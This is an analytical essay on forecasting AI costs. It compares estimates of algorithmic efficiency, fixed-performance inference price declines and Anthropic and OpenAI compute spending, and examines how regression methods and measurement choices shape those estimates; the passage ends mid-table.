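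The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352x figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, and a better-tuned LSTM could reduce it. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Some companies outside the largest ones are not "small developers" in this sense. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* observes that DeepSeek's most important innovations were ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek-V3's training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP was evidently large enough to benefit from them, though it took about a tenth of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B.

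### Why the size of the effect depends on the measurement

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks how fast AI could improve if companies had to rely on better algorithms with a nearly fixed supply of compute. Davidson accepts that many innovations depend on scale but doubts that this distorts recent estimates much. Comparing a method with its rival after training runs have grown a thousandfold inflates the measured gain, but Davidson guesses that AI companies compare this year's methods with last year's, and compute grows only a few-fold in between.

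For example, suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, an efficiency gain of 3.3x. Davidson's correction instead runs the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. Matching the resulting smaller model with the 2025 methods might take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5x.

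A forecast of the cost of an equally capable model needs yet another comparison, because the capability stays fixed and the budget shrinks. If the gain in Davidson's example follows a power law, the 2026 methods would match the 2025 model with about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Performance to match | 2025 methods | 2026 methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3x |
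| 2026 methods on the 2025 budget | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.5x |
| The 2025 model | 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.1x |

Over one year, these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate. But over three years, 3.3x a year compounds to 37x and 2.1x to about 9x, and the true gap would be wider because the budget moves further down the scale each year. Davidson's argument is persuasive for a company that trains near the frontier and measures its progress every few months, but less so for a forecaster who extends the same rate to developers with a thousandth of the compute. Davidson asks AI companies to publish their real numbers, which would settle much of this.

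### What a regression on compute alone misses

In the December 2026 article that disclosed Anthropic's training compute, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic knows its own compute, which outsiders don't, but it published no breakdown that would let readers derive a value of a from Kaplan's statement.

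Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that if frontier training compute grows 5x a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units, to capability each year, while algorithms add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that the researchers measured directly. So even before Anthropic's statement, algorithms accounted for about half of the growth in capability.

A regression of capability on the logarithm of compute, with no term for time, attributes all 0.57 units of improvement to compute. Its slope is 0.57 / 1.61, or 0.35, about double the true effect of 0.168. A forecaster who uses it will expect too much progress from more compute and none from constant compute. The projected cost of training an equally capable model would then fall only with hardware prices, from $139 million to $42 million after three years. If algorithms also improve 6x a year, the cost falls to about $200,000.

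Overestimated compute biases a in the other direction, making it too low. Researchers calculate algorithmic progress as the growth that compute doesn't explain, so if their compute figures for recent models are too high, they attribute too little growth to algorithms. If the overestimate grows by 1.59x a year, as in the earlier example, a measured rate of 6x a year corresponds to a true rate of 9.5x. Overestimating compute therefore overstates both the cost of training frontier models and the cost of matching them later.

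## Projecting the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance

The price of running a model is easier to observe than the cost of training one, because developers publish what they charge and anyone can pay to test a model. Forecasts of training costs depend on compute figures that developers keep secret. Forecasters track the fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which some available model reaches a given benchmark score. Estimates of how fast this price falls range from less than 2x to 900x a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

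### From price lists to a trend

An Epoch AI study from March 2025 shows the usual procedure. The researchers chose a benchmark score, went through the models in order of release, and listed each one that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the listed prices over time.

One of their milestones was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Prices are per million tokens, averaged over three parts input (the text a customer sends) and one part output (the text the model writes):

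| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line falls 40x a year. The actual price fell 46-fold in eleven weeks in early 2024, then hardly moved for seven months.

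Epoch AI repeated this on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and the preferences of human judges. It treated each record score as a milestone and fitted a trend wherever at least four models qualified. Prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The slowest decline was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test, and the fastest was for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond.

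### Price per token and cost per task

A customer who wants a task done pays for all the tokens it takes:

cost per task = tokens used × price per token

With reasoning models, the price per token can fall while the price per answer rises, because the models write long intermediate steps before they answer and customers pay for those steps as output. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) gives the example of a model with a tenth of the token price that needs thirty times as many tokens. If the older model cost $10 per million tokens and used 500 tokens per answer, each answer would cost 0.5 cents. The newer model would cost $1 per million tokens and use 15,000, so each answer would cost 1.5 cents. A regression on token prices would show a tenfold fall even though the cost per answer had tripled.

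For this reason Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. The largest difference was in the trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where token prices fell 400x a year but the cost of the evaluation fell 200x, which implies that token use grew about 2x a year.

In an earlier analysis on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that prices for input tokens were falling almost twice as fast as prices for output tokens. An average that weights input to output three to one therefore overstates the savings for reasoning models, which use mostly output tokens.

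Cost per task can also fall faster than the token price. Developers now sell the same model at several reasoning settings, and a new model on a low setting may match an older one that had to reason at length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the extra cost of reasoning may not last, because the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

### Measuring the cost of a whole benchmark

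*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of each benchmark run instead of the price per token. The researchers first released the study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest prices on archived pages of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering.

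They didn't fit a separate line for each milestone. For each benchmark, they put models with different scores into one regression and controlled for the score:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder to achieve. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. In the main analysis, the researchers dropped every model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

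| Benchmark | Models | Observations | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 53 | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 35 | 4.6x | 2.2x to 9.6x |
| Mock AIME | All | 42 | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| Mock AIME | Open-weight | 30 | 4.7x | 1.9x to 11.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 13 | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The researchers summarise these results as a 5x to 10x fall in price each year. For software engineering, the interval extends below 1x, so the data don't rule out a price rise.

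The researchers used open-weight models to estimate how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms. Anyone can download and serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Open-weight prices fell by 4.6x and 4.7x a year. Dividing these rates by a hardware improvement of 1.43x a year leaves 3.2x and 3.3x, which the researchers attribute to algorithms. They got 1.43x by assuming that hardware costs fell 30% a year, but the title of their source describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, or 1.3x. Using 1.3x would leave about 3.6x for algorithms, and using the 1.49x on Epoch AI's dashboard would leave 3.1x, so the estimate stays at roughly 3x with any of these hardware rates.

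"Algorithms" here means everything that isn't hardware, including better training data and distillation. The estimate depends on keeping only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone would predict. The researchers suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or performance on other tasks.

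### The 13x estimate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, is the broadest of the three studies. It estimates that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, about 8% of the original price remains after four quarters (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall per year.

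The report accounts for the fact that one model can reach different scores at different costs. According to Huxiu, the researchers drew a curve for each model showing how its score rose as they spent more on its reasoning. They then overlaid the curves and read off the lowest cost of each score at each date. That lowest cost might come from an old model reasoning at length or a new one answering briefly.

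Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results and give an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. A thousand questions had cost $300 and now cost 40 cents. The unrounded costs give a 725-fold fall, and the annual rate is

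725^(12/18) ≈ 81x

This example is far from typical. At the report's average rate of 13x a year, the cost would have fallen 47-fold in 18 months, to 0.64 cents a question. A forecast that treats the example as the trend would have costs falling each year by a factor six times as large as the average.

| | Epoch AI | Gundlach and colleagues | Roodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2021 to February 2025 | April 2024 to November 2025 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
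| Unit of price | Million tokens | Benchmark run | Benchmark question or task |
| Method | One line per milestone | One regression per benchmark, controlling for score | Cheapest route to each score across models and reasoning budgets |
| Fall per year | 9x to 900x | 5x to 10x | 13x |

### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. They count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

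Epoch AI's checks are evidence against the first two. Switching from token prices to evaluation costs halved the rate at most, and only in one of six cases. Prices also fell faster in the later part of Epoch AI's data. When the researchers removed all models from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year.

The small number of models is a better explanation. Only four models, spanning seven months, determine the fastest trend, 900x a year. The last of them, Phi 4, cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored exactly 53%, the minimum for that milestone. Epoch AI's scores on this test have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next cheapest models, DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, would have replaced it. Refitting the line with those two gives about 150x a year, a sixth of the original rate.

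Phi 4 is also the last model in the 33% trend. Both trends end on the same day at the same price, but their rates differ because one starts at $37.50 in March 2023 and falls 40x a year, while the other starts at $7.50 in May 2024 and falls 900x a year. Prices fall faster for recently reached milestones partly because the declines have had less time to slow down. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. Costs fell 31x a year in the highest group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7x a year in the lowest.

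The gap between the estimates of 5x to 10x and 13x is small by comparison. In both studies, prices fell faster for mathematics than for other subjects. Roodman and Bye report 16x to 19x a year for mathematics and 7x to 10x for games, so the average depends on the mix of benchmarks. The 13x estimate also lies within the 90% interval for Mock AIME. It is the better starting point for tasks that resemble the benchmarks, because it uses more recent data and the cheapest way for each model to reach a score.

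Someone who pays by the token should expect a much smaller price decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that token prices at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. It used a hedonic regression, which predicts price from measured quality and date, so that the date terms show the price change at constant quality. Tracking only the cheapest model that met a required capability level gave a decline of 1.6x or 2.3x a year, depending on the level.

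Zhu's index leaves out any savings from using fewer tokens, which may explain part of the difference from 13x. Zhu also tried to estimate cost per task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the 2026 report's cost frontier. The resulting intervals include both a rise and a fall in cost per task, and Zhu withdrew the estimate in the paper's first version.

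Nearly all of the fall in Zhu's index came from new models. The list prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year. A company that tests its software with one model and keeps using that model will miss almost the whole decline, so a budget forecast needs an assumption about how often the company will switch models.

### Ordinary, orthogonal and inverse regression

Even with the same prices and dates, the estimated rate of price decline depends on the regression method. An analysis of Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises, found that the cost of achieving a given score halved every 2.43 months with ordinary regression (a 31-fold fall per year), every 1.41 months with orthogonal regression (365-fold) and every 1.03 months with inverse regression (3,200-fold).

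Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line, so all the scatter counts as error in cost. Inverse regression treats the costs as exact and minimises the horizontal distances, so all the scatter counts as error in the release dates. Orthogonal regression allows for both kinds of error and minimises the shortest distance from each point to the line, so its slope lies between the other two.

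The three lines coincide only if every point lies exactly on one line. Otherwise scatter flattens the ordinary line and steepens the inverse one, and the ratio of their slopes equals R²:

ordinary slope / inverse slope = R²

For Aider Polyglot, R² is 1.03 / 2.43, or 0.42, which is low enough for different regression methods to give quite different slopes. The orthogonal result also depends on the choice to treat a two-month error in the date as equivalent to a factor-of-two error in cost. Using one month instead would lengthen the halving time from 1.41 to about 2.0 months and reduce the annual fall from 365x to 69x.

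The same fits on two other sets of data disagree less:

| Data | Ordinary | Orthogonal | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 31x | 365x | 3,200x |
| WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 machine-learning tasks | 33x | 65x | 146x |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, six models from the first table | 43x | 76x | 141x |

A similar choice affects the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Their main regression predicts cost from score and date, but they also ran one that predicts score from cost and date. On GPQA Diamond, a year's progress raised the logit score by 0.68 at constant cost, and a tenfold increase in cost raised it by 0.57. (The published fits are consistent only if this regression uses base-10 logarithms.) At a constant score, the cost therefore falls by 0.68 / 0.57, or 1.19, orders of magnitude a year. This is a 16x fall, compared with 5.3x from the main regression on the same 53 observations.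 On Mock AIME, the second regression gives about 29x and the main one 11.7x. The 13x estimate lies between the two rates on both benchmarks, so the choice of regression could account for the whole difference between the studies.

Ordinary regression is the natural choice for forecasting price on a given date, because companies announce release dates to the day and the price is the unknown. But luck partly determines when a cheap model appears, so the other fits are a useful check. When the fits differ by a factor of 100, as they do for Aider Polyglot, the data cover too short a period or are too scattered to give a reliable annual rate.

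### Extending the decline

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, so a constant rate describes it poorly. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls 75x a year when a model first reaches the score and 4.7x a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Suppose a task costs 30 cents when a model first manages it. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75x to 4.7x over two years and then stays there, the cost follows a different path from the one that a constant 13x implies:

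| Years after the first success | Constant 13x | Slowing decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 cents | 0.80 cents |
| 2 | 0.18 cents | 0.085 cents |
| 3 | 0.014 cents | 0.018 cents |
| 4 | 0.0011 cents | 0.0039 cents |

The average rate understates how fast prices fall soon after models reach a milestone and overstates it later. The age of the milestone matters more for a forecast that starts now. A task that models first managed two years ago would become 22 times cheaper over the next two years at the slower later rate, but 169 times cheaper at the average rate.

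#### Models tuned to benchmarks

As with estimates of training efficiency, tuning to benchmarks and leaked test questions can let a small, cheap model match an older model's score. The measured price then falls even though the price of equally useful work has not. Epoch AI thought developers had used knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024, when the prices it measured also fell fastest.

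Zhu tested how much leaked benchmark questions could affect the estimated fall in token prices. Of the nine main benchmarks that allowed a test, six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one common correction for measurement error it cut the estimated annual price fall from 53% to 30%. The models on sale still gained about as much capability, but the estimated price difference between more and less capable models was about half as large, so the same gain counted as a smaller fall in price. The test can't prove that leaks were the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in other ways. A forecaster can reduce the risk by using benchmarks with private questions, or by testing models on a sample of the work the forecast is about.

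#### Prices below or above cost

Price cuts that come from smaller margins can't go on indefinitely. If a developer's gross margin falls from 60% to 20% while its costs stay the same, its price halves. That one cut multiplies the measured annual rate of price decline by 4 if the rate is measured over six months, but by only 1.26 if it is measured over three years.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by comparing all models with open-weight ones. They find that it accounts for a factor of 1.15 a year in the price decline on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on Mock AIME. These estimates differ too much to support strong conclusions about margins in general, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence in 2025 that falling margins had driven prices down.

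Prices may also be below cost. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that investors have been subsidising AI companies' losses and that prices would have fallen much more slowly otherwise. As a rough bound, suppose prices equalled costs three years ago and companies now charge a tenth of what it costs to serve customers. Prices fell 13x a year, or about 2,200-fold over the three years, so costs would have fallen about 220-fold, or 6x a year. That is still a rapid decline, but with a subsidy this extreme, prices could rise tenfold if investors stopped paying.

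How closely the lowest price follows cost depends partly on which company offers it. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose prices should be near cost, offered the best value at low and middle budgets. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) uses the GPQA example to argue that the leading developers' models are rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If proprietary models set the lowest price, the trend will depend more on how a few companies set their prices.

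List prices also add some uncertainty, because large customers negotiate discounts and developers charge less for repeated input or for work that can wait. If those discounts have grown, customers' actual costs have fallen faster than list prices.

#### Milestones that stay expensive

Epoch AI requires at least four models for each trend, so its 2025 results include a score only after three successively cheaper models have matched the first one to reach it. The published rates therefore exclude scores that no cheaper model has matched, and describe only capabilities that became cheaper. A forecaster who applies these rates to a newly reached score assumes that its price will fall in the same way. One safeguard is to list every milestone, including those with no price cut yet, and to record how long each has gone without one.

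Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes failed attempts, checking and human approval. If a task needs $1 of AI and $4 of human review, a 13-fold fall in the AI price lowers the total cost by 18%, from $5 to $4.08.

A score that no model has reached has no current price to project from, so the forecaster has to estimate when a model will first reach it and what that model will cost to run. Past milestones are a weak guide to that cost, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. The arrival date can matter more than the rate of decline. If a model first completes a task a year from now at $100, the slowing path in the table gives a price of about $2.70 two years from now. If the first success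 comes a year later than expected, still at $100, the price two years from now will be $100.

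## Projecting total spending on inference

Customers' bills can rise while prices fall because the quantity they buy also changes. For inference, that quantity has several parts:

spending = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

The growth factors of these parts multiply. Suppose that after a year a company has 1.5 times as many users, each user gives the model four times as many tasks, and each task takes three times as many tokens. The company uses 18 times as many tokens. If the price per token falls by a factor of 4.5 in the same year, the bill still rises fourfold. This price is an average over the models people use, so it can rise even when every list price falls, if users switch to stronger and more expensive models.

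Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing can be used to roughly separate changes in price from changes in usage. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so usage grew by about 52% and the average price fell by 3.4%. At that rate, the average price would fall by 13% a year, while the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. One likely reason is that customers moved to newer models at similar prices instead of buying last year's capability for less.

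Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew 12.3x over the same year, so if both measures cover the same sales, new customers multiplied revenue by only about 1.4. A forecast based on the number of customers would have missed nearly all of the increase.

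One customer can use so much inference partly because agents work through many steps without waiting for a person. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer, Steinberger, whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each in a month. Even an optimised setup would have cost about $3,000 per agent, far more than any subscription covers.

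### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a company that analyses private firms. You estimates that this spending is growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

A forecaster can check the 4x by converting the quarter to an annual rate of $39.5 billion, which is 91 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are 3.1 years apart:

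91^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3

Dividing the quarter's spending by the full year's, without converting it first, would give growth of only 2.7x a year. Comparing the same months of consecutive years avoids that mistake. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, again 4.3 times the $4.4 billion it spent in the same months of 2025.

The most recent growth is much faster. Sacra's ratios of revenue to compute imply that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, up 78% in three months. At that rate, spending would grow tenfold in a year. Compute costs also rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the 58% figure for the third quarter.

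Part of that jump reflects the higher price of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. As an illustration, suppose this compute cost 50% more than it would have under a multi-year contract. At the multi-year price, the quarter's bill would have been $8.2 billion, and spending would have grown 48% since the second quarter, assuming that quarter included no short-term compute.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending is expected to reach $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, but cautions that there is too little data for a stable trend line. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI did not before 2026. The difference between Anthropic's 4x growth and OpenAI's 3x may therefore partly reflect how each company sells its models.

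Customer spending can grow at a different rate from developers' spending on compute. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue converted to a yearly amount) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. That is close to the growth in its compute spending, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew about three times as fast as its compute spending.

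If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing 4x a year, it would reach about $630 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. At that pace, its $895 billion of commitments, which Rijo describes as covering the next two decades, would last about two and a half years. Anthropic could sign more contracts, but it would need a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024.

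### How developers divide their compute

To project inference spending, a forecaster needs to know how much of the compute bill goes on inference. The available estimates are:

| Developer and period | Total compute | Serving customers | Research, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
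| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | most of the total |

OpenAI's 2025 total is a third of its expected 2026 spending. The even split comes from estimates of how the company used its chips. Epoch AI's 2025 total for Anthropic, based on press reports, is consistent with the later filing. Subtracting the $4.4 billion for the first nine months from that total leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, and Anthropic then spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

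Inference spending grows at the same rate as total compute spending only if its share stays constant:

growth of inference spending = growth of total spending × growth of inference's share

At OpenAI, total spending rose about 2.5x between 2024 and 2025 while inference's share of it rose from 26% to about half, so inference spending rose about 4.6x. At Anthropic, inference's share fell from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026. Between those periods, Anthropic's total spending grew at an annual rate of 3.6x and its inference spending at an annual rate of at most 2.9x. A forecast that assumed inference spending would grow as fast as the total would therefore have been too low for OpenAI and too high for Anthropic.

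The Anthropic comparison is uncertain because the 2025 estimate comes from press reports and the 2026 one from the filing. Together they imply that serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and at most 18 cents in early 2026. Anthropic's margins may have improved that much, but the two sources could also define serving costs differently.

Final training runs account for a small share of total compute spending, about 7% at OpenAI in 2024. The 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example would cost $139 million to $556 million, or 2% to 6% of Anthropic's compute bill for half a year. Three runs at the higher cost would be less than a fifth of that bill, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

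In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. Anthropic estimated that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research and development took two-thirds of all Anthropic's compute that week, those shares would be 4% and 8% of the total.

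The 12% also depends on what counts as inference. When an AI agent writes research code or a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning, it generates tokens just as it would for a customer. The chips are running inference, but the company records the cost as research. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether inference spending covers only use by customers or all use of trained models.

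Developers can also move compute between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A forecast that subtracted the restricted work from OpenAI's spending would have greatly overstated the saving.

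### How much more AI the spending buys

With a price trend and a spending trend, a forecaster can calculate how fast quantity must be growing. If the price of AI at a fixed level of performance falls 13x a year and spending rises 4x, then

growth of quantity = 4 / (1/13) = 4 × 13 = 52

Buyers would need to use 52 times as much AI of that quality each year. The arithmetic is correct, but the two trends describe different purchases. The 4x is what Anthropic pays for all its compute, most of which goes to research. The 13x is the fall in what customers pay for a particular benchmark score. Using other measures of spending changes the answer a great deal:

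| Measure of spending | Growth per year | Implied growth of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serving customers | at most 2.9x | at most 38x |
| OpenAI, all compute | 3x | 39x |
| Anthropic, all compute | 4x | 52x |
| Anthropic's revenue | 12.3x | 160x |

Revenue is the closest match to the price trend, because both measure what customers pay. But the implied 160x growth in quantity is the least believable figure in the table, because it assumes that customers keep buying the same level of performance as its price falls, whereas they actually keep moving to newer models. If the average price they pay falls only 13% a year, as Anthropic's third-quarter figures suggest, revenue growth of 12.3x implies that quantity grew about 14x. That quantity covers a mix of models that improves each year, so the 14x and the 160x don't measure the same thing.

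The growth of inference capacity is another check. Worldwide capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year, so doing 52 times as much work of fixed quality would require smaller models and better software to make each unit of capacity 11 times as productive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3x a year, which would bring total growth to only 14x. A single company can grow faster than the world by taking a larger share of the chips, so this doesn't rule out 52x for Anthropic, but it makes 52x a poor assumption for the industry.

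Economists describe how buyers respond to price with an elasticity, ε. If quantity is proportional to price^(−ε), then spending is proportional to price^(1−ε), and a price cut raises total spending whenever ε is greater than 1. The example implies

ε = log(52) / log(13) ≈ 1.5

If the 1.5 figure is taken literally, halving the price would raise the quantity bought by a factor of 2.9 and spending by about 45%. But newer models can do work that older ones couldn't, so demand would have grown even at constant prices. The figure is calculated as if price cuts caused all of that growth, so a forecaster who used it to predict the effect of a price cut alone would probably overestimate the extra spending.

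Supply also affects total spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In a shortage, sellers have less reason to pass on lower costs, so a forecast can't simply assume that prices will keep falling at their past rate while usage grows much larger.

### Ord and Denain on whether high inference costs last

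The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference is becoming a lasting economic burden. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden for any given task is temporary.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so developers have to pay for more inference to get the benefit. This cost recurs with every use, so if further progress depends on longer outputs, the most advanced capabilities will stay expensive.

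Ord also argues that spending more on reinforcement learning is a poor alternative. Ord cites a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. With 100 times as much inference, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 (100²) times as much reinforcement learning. This result is sensitive to rounding. If 100 times as much reinforcement learning adds 33 points instead of 30, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much.

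Denain accepts that new capabilities often need a lot of inference and that the cost can be significant at first. But Ord's examples were all leading models when they were released, so they don't show what happens to the cost of a task afterwards. Developers can lower that cost by training smaller models to imitate the leading one, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips.

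On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Over eight months, that is equivalent to about 5x a year, the lower end of Denain's general estimate of 5x to 10x.

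Denain is less sure that this pace will continue. There may be a size below which models can't act as capable agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be less reliable, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Denain also points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its reinforcement learning chart, and that better training methods can steepen the curve. These points are good reasons not to rely on the 10,000x figure, but they don't establish the correct one.

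Ord and Denain are mostly describing different costs. Ord's is the cost of using the best capability available each year, and Denain's is the cost of one capability as it ages. Suppose a task costs $50,000 when AI first manages it, an example Denain uses, and becomes ten times cheaper each year. A company does that task once a year and each year adds a new one that also starts at $50,000:

| Year | Newest task | Older tasks | Total |
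|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | none | $50,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $5,500 | $55,500 |

Each task quickly becomes cheap, as Denain expects, but the company's bill never falls, and by the third year the newest task accounts for 90% of it. The bill would rise if new tasks started at higher prices. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best model on a benchmark has been rising by 3x to 18x a year. Older tasks could also raise the bill if the company did them more than ten times as often after each tenfold price cut.

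Denain's rate is therefore the right one for budgeting a fixed job, such as processing the same kind of invoice every month. Ord's concern applies better to the total bill of a company that keeps adopting new capabilities. Denain, crediting the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, notes that whether such a bill is a burden depends on how it compares with the cost of paying people to do the same work.

### Extending a series that doubles every month

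In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage had recently been doubling roughly every month. It based this on breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at some date T. With one break, the equation is

log(usage) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. This kind of fit can describe a sudden change well, but the latest slope may depend on only a few months of data.

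OpenAI's figures are for the median researcher and value tokens at the prices outside customers pay. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes the company's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. The July figure was $162, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*. By mid-August it was over $600. Extending different parts of this short series to December gives very different forecasts:

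| Months used | Change in daily usage | Doubling time | Forecast for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
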